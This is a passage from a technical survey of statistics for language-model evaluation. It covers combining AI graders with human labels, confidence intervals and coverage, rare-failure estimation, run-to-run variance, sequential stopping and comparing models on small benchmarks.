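Fiedler tested this on two models of similar accuracy, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with questions from MMLU-Pro. The graders saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and had to say whether it led to the right answer. Human labels were replaced by the answer key on a random third of the questions. The table shows estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points, with Mistral Large as the grader:

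| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw grades | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, rates from Qwen's answers for both | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates for each model | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Corrected estimate, λ estimated for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Mistral Large marked 98.8% of Qwen's right answers as correct, but only 74.6% of Gemma's. With the grader's rates for Qwen, the formula put Gemma's accuracy at 24%, when it was really 77%. The 95% interval for Gemma's lead over Qwen ran from −49 to −19 points, although Gemma was actually ahead. Using separate rates for each model gave an interval of −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better.

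Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval, and checking whether the values differ. In biology they clearly did. In mathematics the difference in J was within the noise, but using shared rates still produced an interval that excluded zero. The check also needs human grades for the new model, which reduces the amount of human grading saved.

In biology, the corrected estimate had the right sign but was too high, and three of its four intervals (two graders, two label budgets) missed the true lead. Fiedler describes the estimates as biased upwards, but an unlucky sample is a more likely explanation, because all four used the same random third of the questions and so amount to one draw.

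The dispute between Lee and colleagues and Fiedler largely goes away when the goal is one model's score on the full benchmark. The evaluator draws the sample for human grading at random from that model's answers, so nothing has to carry over from other data, and the corrected estimate is the more precise of the two.

Rates can also change when the model stays the same. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and varied only the share of "yes" verdicts among the examples in the grader's prompt. A prompt with mostly "yes" examples raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one set of questions about videos and by 15.6 on another. A prompt with mostly "no" examples had no such effect. After any change to the prompt, the evaluator has to rerun the grader on the whole benchmark, including the human-graded sample. The human labels remain valid because they concern the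 answers.

### Why a grader rarely saves more than half the labels

Dorner and colleagues argue that when the model under test is at least as good as its grader, automatic grades can at most double the value of each human label. The argument has four steps:

1. People grade a uniformly random sample of the answers. The estimator has to be unbiased for any model and any grader, and it uses only the verdicts, not the content of the questions.
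2. Under those conditions, no estimator has a lower variance than the corrected estimate with the best λ. So n human labels are worth at most n/(1 − ρ²).
3. The grader's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are.
4. It follows that ρ² is at most one half, so n labels are worth at most 2n.

An example shows how the fourth point follows from the third. If a model with 90% accuracy gives 100 answers, 10 are wrong. A grader that is also 90% accurate makes 10 errors on them. If it catches all 10 wrong answers, its errors are all right answers that it failed, so half of its 20 fails are mistaken. If it misses four of the wrong answers, it has six correct fails and six mistaken ones, so half are still mistaken. With a less accurate grader, more than half of the fails are mistaken.

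In the best case, the grader catches every wrong answer. 100 labels are then as good as 180 for the 90% model, and as good as 140 when the model and the grader are both 70% accurate. In general, when the grader is as accurate as the model, the effective number of labels grows by a factor of at most 2θ, where θ is the model's accuracy, so it gets close to doubling only for models that are almost perfect.

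The third point is the most questionable. It is reasonable when the grader has to answer the question itself, as with a multiple-choice test and no answer key. But checking an answer can be much easier than producing it, for instance with a reference solution. On a large benchmark, a grader that passes 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones would make each label on the 70% model as informative as 4.6 labels without the grader. Dorner and colleagues mention this exception, as well as tasks with plenty of data for training a specialised grader. They add that unequal sampling might do somewhat better than their limit, though in their tests stratified sampling rarely did.

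Even a grader that is more accurate than the model may not double the effective number of labels. The 90%/20% grader agrees with the truth on 87% of the 70% model's answers, and it makes 100 labels worth about 190. A fixed grader becomes less useful as models improve. For a model with 95% accuracy, the same grader makes 100 labels worth only 125, because most of the answers it marks wrong are actually right.

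Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible gain on MMLU with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as graders. The gain was below two, often well below, except when these models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was also below two on MT-Bench, a set of conversations on which experts had compared six models' answers. Using the grader's probability for each answer instead of a pass or fail always increased the gain. With Llama 3.1 405B as the grader, the gain was still below two for models of similar or greater strength, but slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5 points less accurate than the grader.

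A grader's rate of agreement with people is a poor guide to the gain from using it. If a model is 95% accurate, a grader that passes every answer is right 95% of the time but gives no information about which answers are wrong. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) therefore proposes ranking graders by ρ², the share of human labels they save. To compare two translation systems, the paper uses the correlation between the differences in human scores and the differences in automatic scores on the same text. An evaluator with several candidate graders should choose among them using labels from earlier models, not the new sample.

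### Later results

According to Dorner and colleagues, earlier studies found that automatic grades rarely raised the effective sample size by more than 50%, and never by 100%. A later result from Amazon, in *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026), fits this. The paper estimates how many of the first four results of a product search are relevant. Because people grade individual results but the score is for the whole query, the method converts the automatic grader's probabilities for the four results into an expected score for the query, then applies the usual correction.

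On a public set of search queries, 30 human-graded queries gave a standard error of 4.45 points. Adding 60,000 queries graded by Claude 3 Sonnet reduced it to 3.50, about what 48 human-graded queries would give. The automatic grading cost $946, or roughly $50 for each human-graded query it replaced. With Claude 3 Haiku, the standard error was 3.86 and the grading cost $79, or about $8 for each one replaced.

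The figures are rough, because each standard error comes from 50 random draws and is uncertain by about 10%. Another table in the paper gives 4.45 for the same set-up with Sonnet, no better than human labels alone, and 3.45 with just 300 automatically graded queries. The researchers also adjusted the grader's confidence using the same 30 labels that correct it, so without cross-fitting the estimate isn't exactly unbiased.

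Divekar and Majumder then used the method to choose between the existing search system and two new versions, with 100 human-graded queries and 8,400 others. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports that the method correctly identified the best version, which raised daily sales by 4% in a live test. This is weak evidence for the correction. That version already ranked first on every measure using the 100 human-graded queries alone. After the correction, the two new versions were within a point of each other, and the other new version was slightly ahead on some measures.

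### When the human labels are wrong

All of this assumes that the human grades are correct, and a better automatic grader doesn't fix errors in them. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit applies to crowdworkers too. If the workers' majority verdict is less accurate than the model, their labels are much less useful than an expert's.

One remedy is to correct twice. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, consider a common arrangement in which ordinary annotators label a random sample and an expert reviews a random part of it. In its simplest form, their estimate is

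share passed by the grader on all answers
+ average of (annotator − grader) on the annotators' sample
+ average of (expert − annotator) on the expert's sample

Suppose the grader passes 69% of the 10,000 answers. Annotators label 400 of them and pass 74%, while the grader passes 70% of the same 400, so the estimate rises by 4 points to 73%. An expert then reviews 100 of those 400 and passes 71%, while the annotators passed 75% of the same 100, so the estimate falls by 4 points to 69%.

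For the same reason as before, the estimate is unbiased even if the annotators are poor, as long as the expert's verdicts are right and the expert's sample is random with known probabilities. The expert can review answers the annotators disagree on more often than others, if the reviewed answers are weighted to correct for this. Reviewing only the disagreements can bias the estimate, because two annotators can agree on the same mistake.

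In simulations and in tests on Wikipedia discussion comments, Chew and Williams found that this method reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using the expert's labels alone, which is equivalent to having about 23–45% more expert labels. They mostly estimated how a label varies with other characteristics, as in a regression, but the method also covers simple averages. The gain depends on how well the annotators' labels predict the expert's.

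Without an expert, the evaluator has to rely on assumptions. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) combines several annotators' labels, any of which may be wrong, but this requires conditions that random sampling does not guarantee. For subjective tasks, there may be no truth beyond the grading procedure. Chew and Williams define the correct label as the one the expert review would assign, so they estimate accuracy by that expert's standards.

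## Confidence intervals and when they can be trusted

With λ = 0.8, the running example gave an estimate of 69.2%, and the evaluator still needs an error bar for it. The labelled sample supplies everything required. For each labelled item, the evaluator computes the adjusted outcome

rᵢ = yᵢ − λpᵢ

An item with a prediction of 0.9 gives 0.28 if the model solves it and −0.72 if the model fails it. The width of the interval depends on how much these numbers vary:

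standard error = √[(1 − n/N) × s²/n], where s² = Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² / (n − 1)

95% interval = estimate ± 1.96 × standard error

When ρ is 0.6, the adjusted outcomes have a standard deviation of about 0.367, compared with 0.458 for the raw outcomes. The standard error is 3.65 points, so the interval is 69.2% ± 7.2 points, or about 62% to 76%. The plain sample mean would have an interval of ±8.9 points.

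### Unbiased estimates with bad intervals

If the evaluator drew many samples and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of those intervals should contain θ. The actual share is called the coverage.

A confidence interval can contain the true accuracy less often than it should even when the estimate is unbiased, because the evaluator estimates the spread from the same small sample. This happens most often when the evaluator also estimates λ from those labels. The fitted λ is the value that makes the adjusted outcomes vary least in that sample, so s² comes out too small. By the normal formula in "How much precision the correction gains", with ρ = 0.6, the error bar is about 8% too narrow with 20 labels and less than 2% too narrow with 100. Cross-fitting λ avoids the problem.

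Coverage falls much further when the predictor is flexible. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a simulation in which the same labels were used to fit a predictor and to correct it. With 10% of the data labelled, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 58% of the time. Coverage rose to 84% with 20% labelled and 91% with 30%. Cross-fitting brought coverage close to 95% when at least 20% of the data was labelled, but left it slightly short at 10%. Intervals based on a crude predictor fixed in advance were wide but kept their 95% coverage.

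### Small samples and scores near 100%

The factor 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which approximates the distribution of an average over many items well when no single item has much influence on it. The approximation is poor when the sample contains only a few failures. For example, if the target model solves all 100 labelled items, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0/99) = 0, so the evaluator would report 100% ± 0 even though the model might fail some of the unlabelled items.

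An exact bound is based on which failure rates could plausibly have produced this sample. If the model fails a share f of items, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 draws is (1 − f)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when f is 2.95%, so failure rates up to about 3% are still consistent with the data. For a sample of n items with no failures, the limit is about 3/n. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% on each side, which raises the upper limit for 100 draws to 3.6%.

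The usual formula often fails in this range. If a model's true accuracy is 99% on 10,000 items, about 36% of random samples of 100 contain no wrong answers. Each of those samples gives a zero-width interval at 100%, so the "95%" interval contains the true accuracy only about 64% of the time.

Two standard replacements work for a plain random sample. The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the exact calculation to any number of failures. The Wilson interval uses the standard error at each candidate accuracy instead of at the observed one. The Wilson interval is 96.3% to 100% for 100 correct out of 100, and 64.6% to 81.6% for 74 out of 100, which is almost the same as the usual interval.

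Many evaluators use the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the labelled items and measures how much the average varies. It can't help when the model gets all 100 labelled items right, because every new sample will also contain 100 successes. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recommends adding one made-up success and one made-up failure before resampling. In its simulations, this gave acceptable coverage at every sample size and accuracy.

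The corrected estimate has the same weakness, and there is no equally simple fix. If the model solves all 100 labelled items and its predicted chance of success on each was close to 99%, the adjusted outcomes barely vary and the error bar almost disappears. When the sample contains only a few failures, the exact interval for the plain mean is safer.

Heavy weights cause a similar problem, as in the earlier example where most samples missed all 500 items with tiny selection probabilities. One check is to drop the label with the largest weight and see how far the interval moves.

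### Measuring very rare failures

Some uses require a model that almost never fails, and estimating such a low failure rate takes a very large sample. To estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error a tenth that size, an evaluator needs about 10 million random runs. A fixed benchmark of 10,000 items can't measure a rate that low, because a single failure is a rate of 1 in 10,000.

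Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, got around this by varying the names and numbers in templates of school maths problems to generate about 100,000 versions of each. They asked the model each version several times and counted a failure when the majority answer was wrong. The failures were heavily concentrated. For example, on a template about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, came from versions that contained the fraction 2/7.

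Their method finds such patterns and samples from them:

1. Draw versions uniformly and record which ones fail.
2. Raise the chance of drawing the names and numbers that appear in the failures.
3. Repeat for ten rounds.
4. Mix in a uniform share of 10–50%, so that every version keeps a reasonable chance.
5. Weight each failure by its uniform chance divided by the chance with which it was drawn.

The last step is the inverse-probability weighting from "Choosing informative items and correcting for the choice". In the best case, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many runs as the method for an interval of the same width. In most other cases the factor was between 1 and 17. The method gained almost nothing for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a template that the model failed 2.6% of the time, because those failures were spread out.

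On one template, three models that all scored above 99.9% had failure rates of 0.025%, 0.033% and 0.061%. An ordinary benchmark would have shown them as equal. When a model never failed in a million draws, Kim and colleagues reported the exact upper confidence limit on its failure rate, 0.00053%.

The 156-fold figure should be read with some caution because Kim and colleagues used the bell-curve formula for their 99% intervals and reported only the settings in which coverage was within one percentage point of 99%. They could check coverage because they could compute the true rate from the many answers they had stored for every version. An evaluator with a new model can't make that check, and wouldn't notice a version that fails but never turns up in the search.

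Near 100%, errors in the answer key also matter more than sampling noise. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) checked models' apparent mistakes by hand on popular, nearly solved benchmarks. On most of them, the majority of the mistakes came from wrong labels or bad questions. A narrow interval around 98% is of little use if most of the missing 2% comes from errors in the benchmark.

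### Items that come in groups

Reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and multilingual tests ask the same question in several languages. A model that misreads the passage tends to fail all of its questions, so ten questions on one passage contain less information than ten separate ones. Miller handles this with the clustered standard error from the social sciences. The evaluator adds up the deviations yᵢ − ȳ within each group, then computes

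clustered standard error = (1/n) × √[Σ (group total)²]

If the outcomes in a group are unrelated, their deviations mostly cancel and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one, but if they move together, the deviations add up and the clustered error is larger. On results from Anthropic's models, the clustered error was 1.1 times the ordinary one on RACE-H, 1.9 times on MGSM and 3.05 times on DROP. At that ratio, DROP's 9,622 questions on 588 passages give only as much precision as about 1,030 independent questions.

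Those figures are for generalized accuracy, where the passages are a sample from a wider population. For the full-benchmark score, the right formula depends on how the evaluator draws the items. If the evaluator draws 100 questions individually from the whole list, the ordinary formula is correct even when outcomes within a passage agree strongly, because its derivation requires no assumptions about those outcomes.

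Drawing whole groups is different. Suppose an evaluator picks ten passages at random and asks all ten questions on each. The variance is then larger by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the group size and r is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. With r = 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The error bar widens from ±9 points to ±15, so the 100 labels are worth about 36. The estimated error bar is also unreliable, because it rests on only ten group totals.

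### Answers that change from run to run

θ is the score of one complete run, so its interval leaves out the difference between one run and the next. On benchmarks for agents, that difference can be as large as the improvements people publish. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Depending on which run they picked, the score of the same agent varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting that is meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible.

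If the tasks' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Miller's example, the theoretical run-to-run standard deviation of accuracy on 500 tasks is √(1/6 ÷ 500), or 1.8 points. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues found that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36.

How much scores vary between runs depends on the agent and the benchmark. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, the scores of eight agents had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points over three rounds. The same agents came first, second and last in every round. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 computer-use tasks, and 48 of the tasks got the same score every time.

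An evaluator who wants the average over many runs has to add the run-to-run part separately:

variance = [(1 − n/N) × variance of qᵢ + average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)] / n

where qᵢ is the model's chance of solving item i. The finite-population factor shrinks only the first term, because labelling every item once still leaves the randomness of that run. Repeating an item reduces only the second. In Miller's example, 200 runs spent on 200 different items of a large benchmark give 25% less variance than 100 items run twice. Repeats pay off when the evaluator has run out of items.

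Lowering the temperature can reduce the noise with less computation, but Miller advises against it because it can also change the quantity being measured. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly range evenly from one third to one, for an average of 67%. At temperature 0 it always gives its more likely answer, which removes the noise but raises its accuracy to 75%.

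### Guarantees at any sample size

The intervals so far are approximate, and they get better as the sample grows. Some bounds guarantee their coverage at every sample size, whatever the outcomes look like. The simplest is Hoeffding's inequality. For a plain random sample of right-or-wrong outcomes, it gives a 95% half-width of

√(ln 40 / 2n)

This is 13.6 points with 100 labels, compared with 8.9 for the usual formula on the 70% model.

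Such bounds give much wider intervals when items are selected with unequal probabilities. Wu and colleagues calculated that a related bound, Azuma–Hoeffding, would give Factorized Active Querying a half-width of 1.57 with 1,200 labels, which is wider than the whole scale from 0 to 1. Their method's uniform share of 0.05 means that one label can count up to 20 times as much as usual. The bound has to allow for an error of that size at every draw, so the half-width is 20 × √(2 ln 40 / 1,200) = 1.57. They therefore use the bell-curve interval, whose coverage fell short by less than a percentage point at the smallest budgets.

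A betting argument gives tighter guarantees. For every candidate score, the evaluator imagines starting with $1 and betting against the claim that this is the true score. For example, if the claim is that the accuracy is 50%, each right answer could multiply the money by 1.4 and each wrong answer by 0.6. If the claim is true, the average multiplier is 1, so the game is fair. A player in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20, so the evaluator rejects the claim if the money reaches $20. The interval contains every score that isn't rejected.

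If the true accuracy is 70%, these bets reject an accuracy of 50% after about 36 labels on average. The method adapts to the data because the money grows faster when outcomes are consistent. The 5% limit covers the whole sequence of bets, so the evaluator can check the interval after every label.

### Stopping once the result looks good

An ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed beforehand. Checking after every batch, and stopping when the interval is narrow enough or clears a threshold, creates more chances to be wrong. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance that at least one 95% interval misses the true score is about 19%. Stopping as soon as the score looks high also biases the estimate upwards.

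An evaluator who plans a few checks in advance can use a higher confidence level for each one. For five checks, computing 99% intervals instead of 95% ones makes each about 31% wider and keeps the chance that any of them misses the true accuracy below 5%.

Checking after every label requires a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true score simultaneously with 95% probability. *CELEUS* (2026) builds one with bets like those above. It adds a smaller model's predictions to the LURE construction and more often selects items on which those predictions are likely to be wrong. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, regroups the items using the same data that it uses for the interval. In a simulated test, Cer-Eval's intervals missed the true value in 16.1% of runs instead of the intended 5%, while those from CELEUS missed it in 2.1%.

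The table shows the median number of labels needed to reach an error bar of ±2.5 points for accuracy on the wider population:

| Benchmark | Items | Betting alone, random sampling | CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (tone of film reviews) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,156 |
| MMLU | 115,700 | 8,144 | 3,242 |
| AG News (topics of news stories) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 5,840 |

The savings of 54–62% are relative to another sequential method. A plain random sample of a fixed size, with no predictions, needs at most 1,540 labels to reach ±2.5 points by the usual formula, or about 2,950 by Hoeffding's, which guarantees coverage. An evaluator who only wants an interval of a certain width can therefore label fewer items by fixing the sample size in advance. The sequential method is worth using when an early answer is valuable, for example when a model is so far from a safety threshold that a few dozen labels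 show which side it is on. CELEUS also runs the target model on every item, so it reduces only the grading. Its point estimate is unbiased only at a sample size fixed in advance.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, designed confidence sequences for the setting of Factorized Active Querying, using predictions from earlier models' records. One version bets on the corrected estimate from each draw. The other compares how well the predictions explain each outcome with how well the candidate score could explain it. The second version was faster when the true chances were known, but wrong predictions slowed it more than the first.

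Small selection probabilities hurt the betting version because one heavily weighted label could bankrupt the player, so the bets must be small enough to rule that out. In simulations with 500 items, uniform sampling did well in all five scenarios, and no way of choosing items was best in every one. Each scenario had only 16 runs, so small differences mean little. The simulations also tested a grid of candidate scores, and Hsu and Shekhar warn that this shortcut does not guarantee the stated coverage.

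### Comparing two models

The gap between two models has its own interval, and its width depends on whether both models answered the same items. For a sample of n shared items,

variance of the gap = (1/n − 1/N) × (S_A² + S_B² − 2 × covariance of the outcomes)

The covariance is positive when the models tend to fail on the same items, so subtracting it twice lowers the standard error of the gap when they share items. With separate samples, the covariance is zero. Suppose the models' accuracies are 70% and 72% and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5. With 100 items each, the standard error of the gap is 6.4 points for separate samples and 4.5 for shared ones. Miller recommends analysing the differences item by item whenever the data allow it. An evaluator who has predictions for both models can use adjusted outcomes in the same formula, as CollabEval does.

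The number of labels still grows quickly as the gap shrinks. The table shows how many items each model needs on the 10,000-item benchmark for an 80% chance that the 95% interval excludes zero, with the variances from this example:

| True gap | Separate samples | Same items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,140 | 610 |
| 2 | 4,470 | 2,880 |
| 1 | 7,640 | 6,180 |
| 0.5 | 9,280 | 8,660 |

The survey by Ling and colleagues likewise warns that separating close models may take almost the full benchmark, even with methods that stop early.

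A benchmark of limited size may never have enough questions to support conclusions about the wider population of questions. In Miller's example with 198 questions and one answer per question, the smallest accuracy gap between two models that an evaluator can reliably detect is 13.2 points. Ten answers per question reduce it to 7.5 points. Detecting a 3-point gap takes about 969 questions, even if the evaluator knows each model's exact chance of solving each question.

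### How reliable are very small benchmarks?

Several methods from "Estimating the score from predictions alone" are claimed to work with as few as ten items. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) tested how well such small sets reproduce the full benchmark's ordering of two models in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* For each method and size, they found the smallest gap between two models at which the small set put the better one first at least 80% of the time. They used up to 470 models from public leaderboards, with 300 as reference models, and averaged over 50 random splits.

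With ten items, no method could reliably order models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro or 6.5 on GPQA. Anchor points were the best method at this size. On MMLU, models had to be 12.5 points apart for the *tinyBenchmarks* items to order them reliably, and 20 points apart for random items. With about 250 items or more, random sampling was competitive with the other methods, and the smallest reliable gap was 2 points or less.

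Estimates from anchor points stopped improving as the sample grew. When Yauney and colleagues selected 1,000 anchors from MMLU-Pro, 47% of them represented only themselves, while the largest tenth of the groups contained half of all the items. The anchors for those large groups therefore carried half of the weight, which may explain why anchors sometimes do worse than random items in larger samples.

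Developers usually compare models of similar size, which are harder to tell apart. Among 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, 51% of pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, every method needed a gap of at least 5 points to distinguish two models. With 1,000 items, most methods needed a gap of 2 points, and 21% of the pairs were still too close.

Ranking the better model first 80% of the time is also a weak standard of evidence, because it requires a gap of only 0.84 standard errors. At that gap, the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero in about 13% of samples, so an evaluator would usually pick the right model without being able to show that it was better. That may be enough for choosing between two training runs, where a wrong choice does little harm, but not for announcing that a new model is better than an old one.
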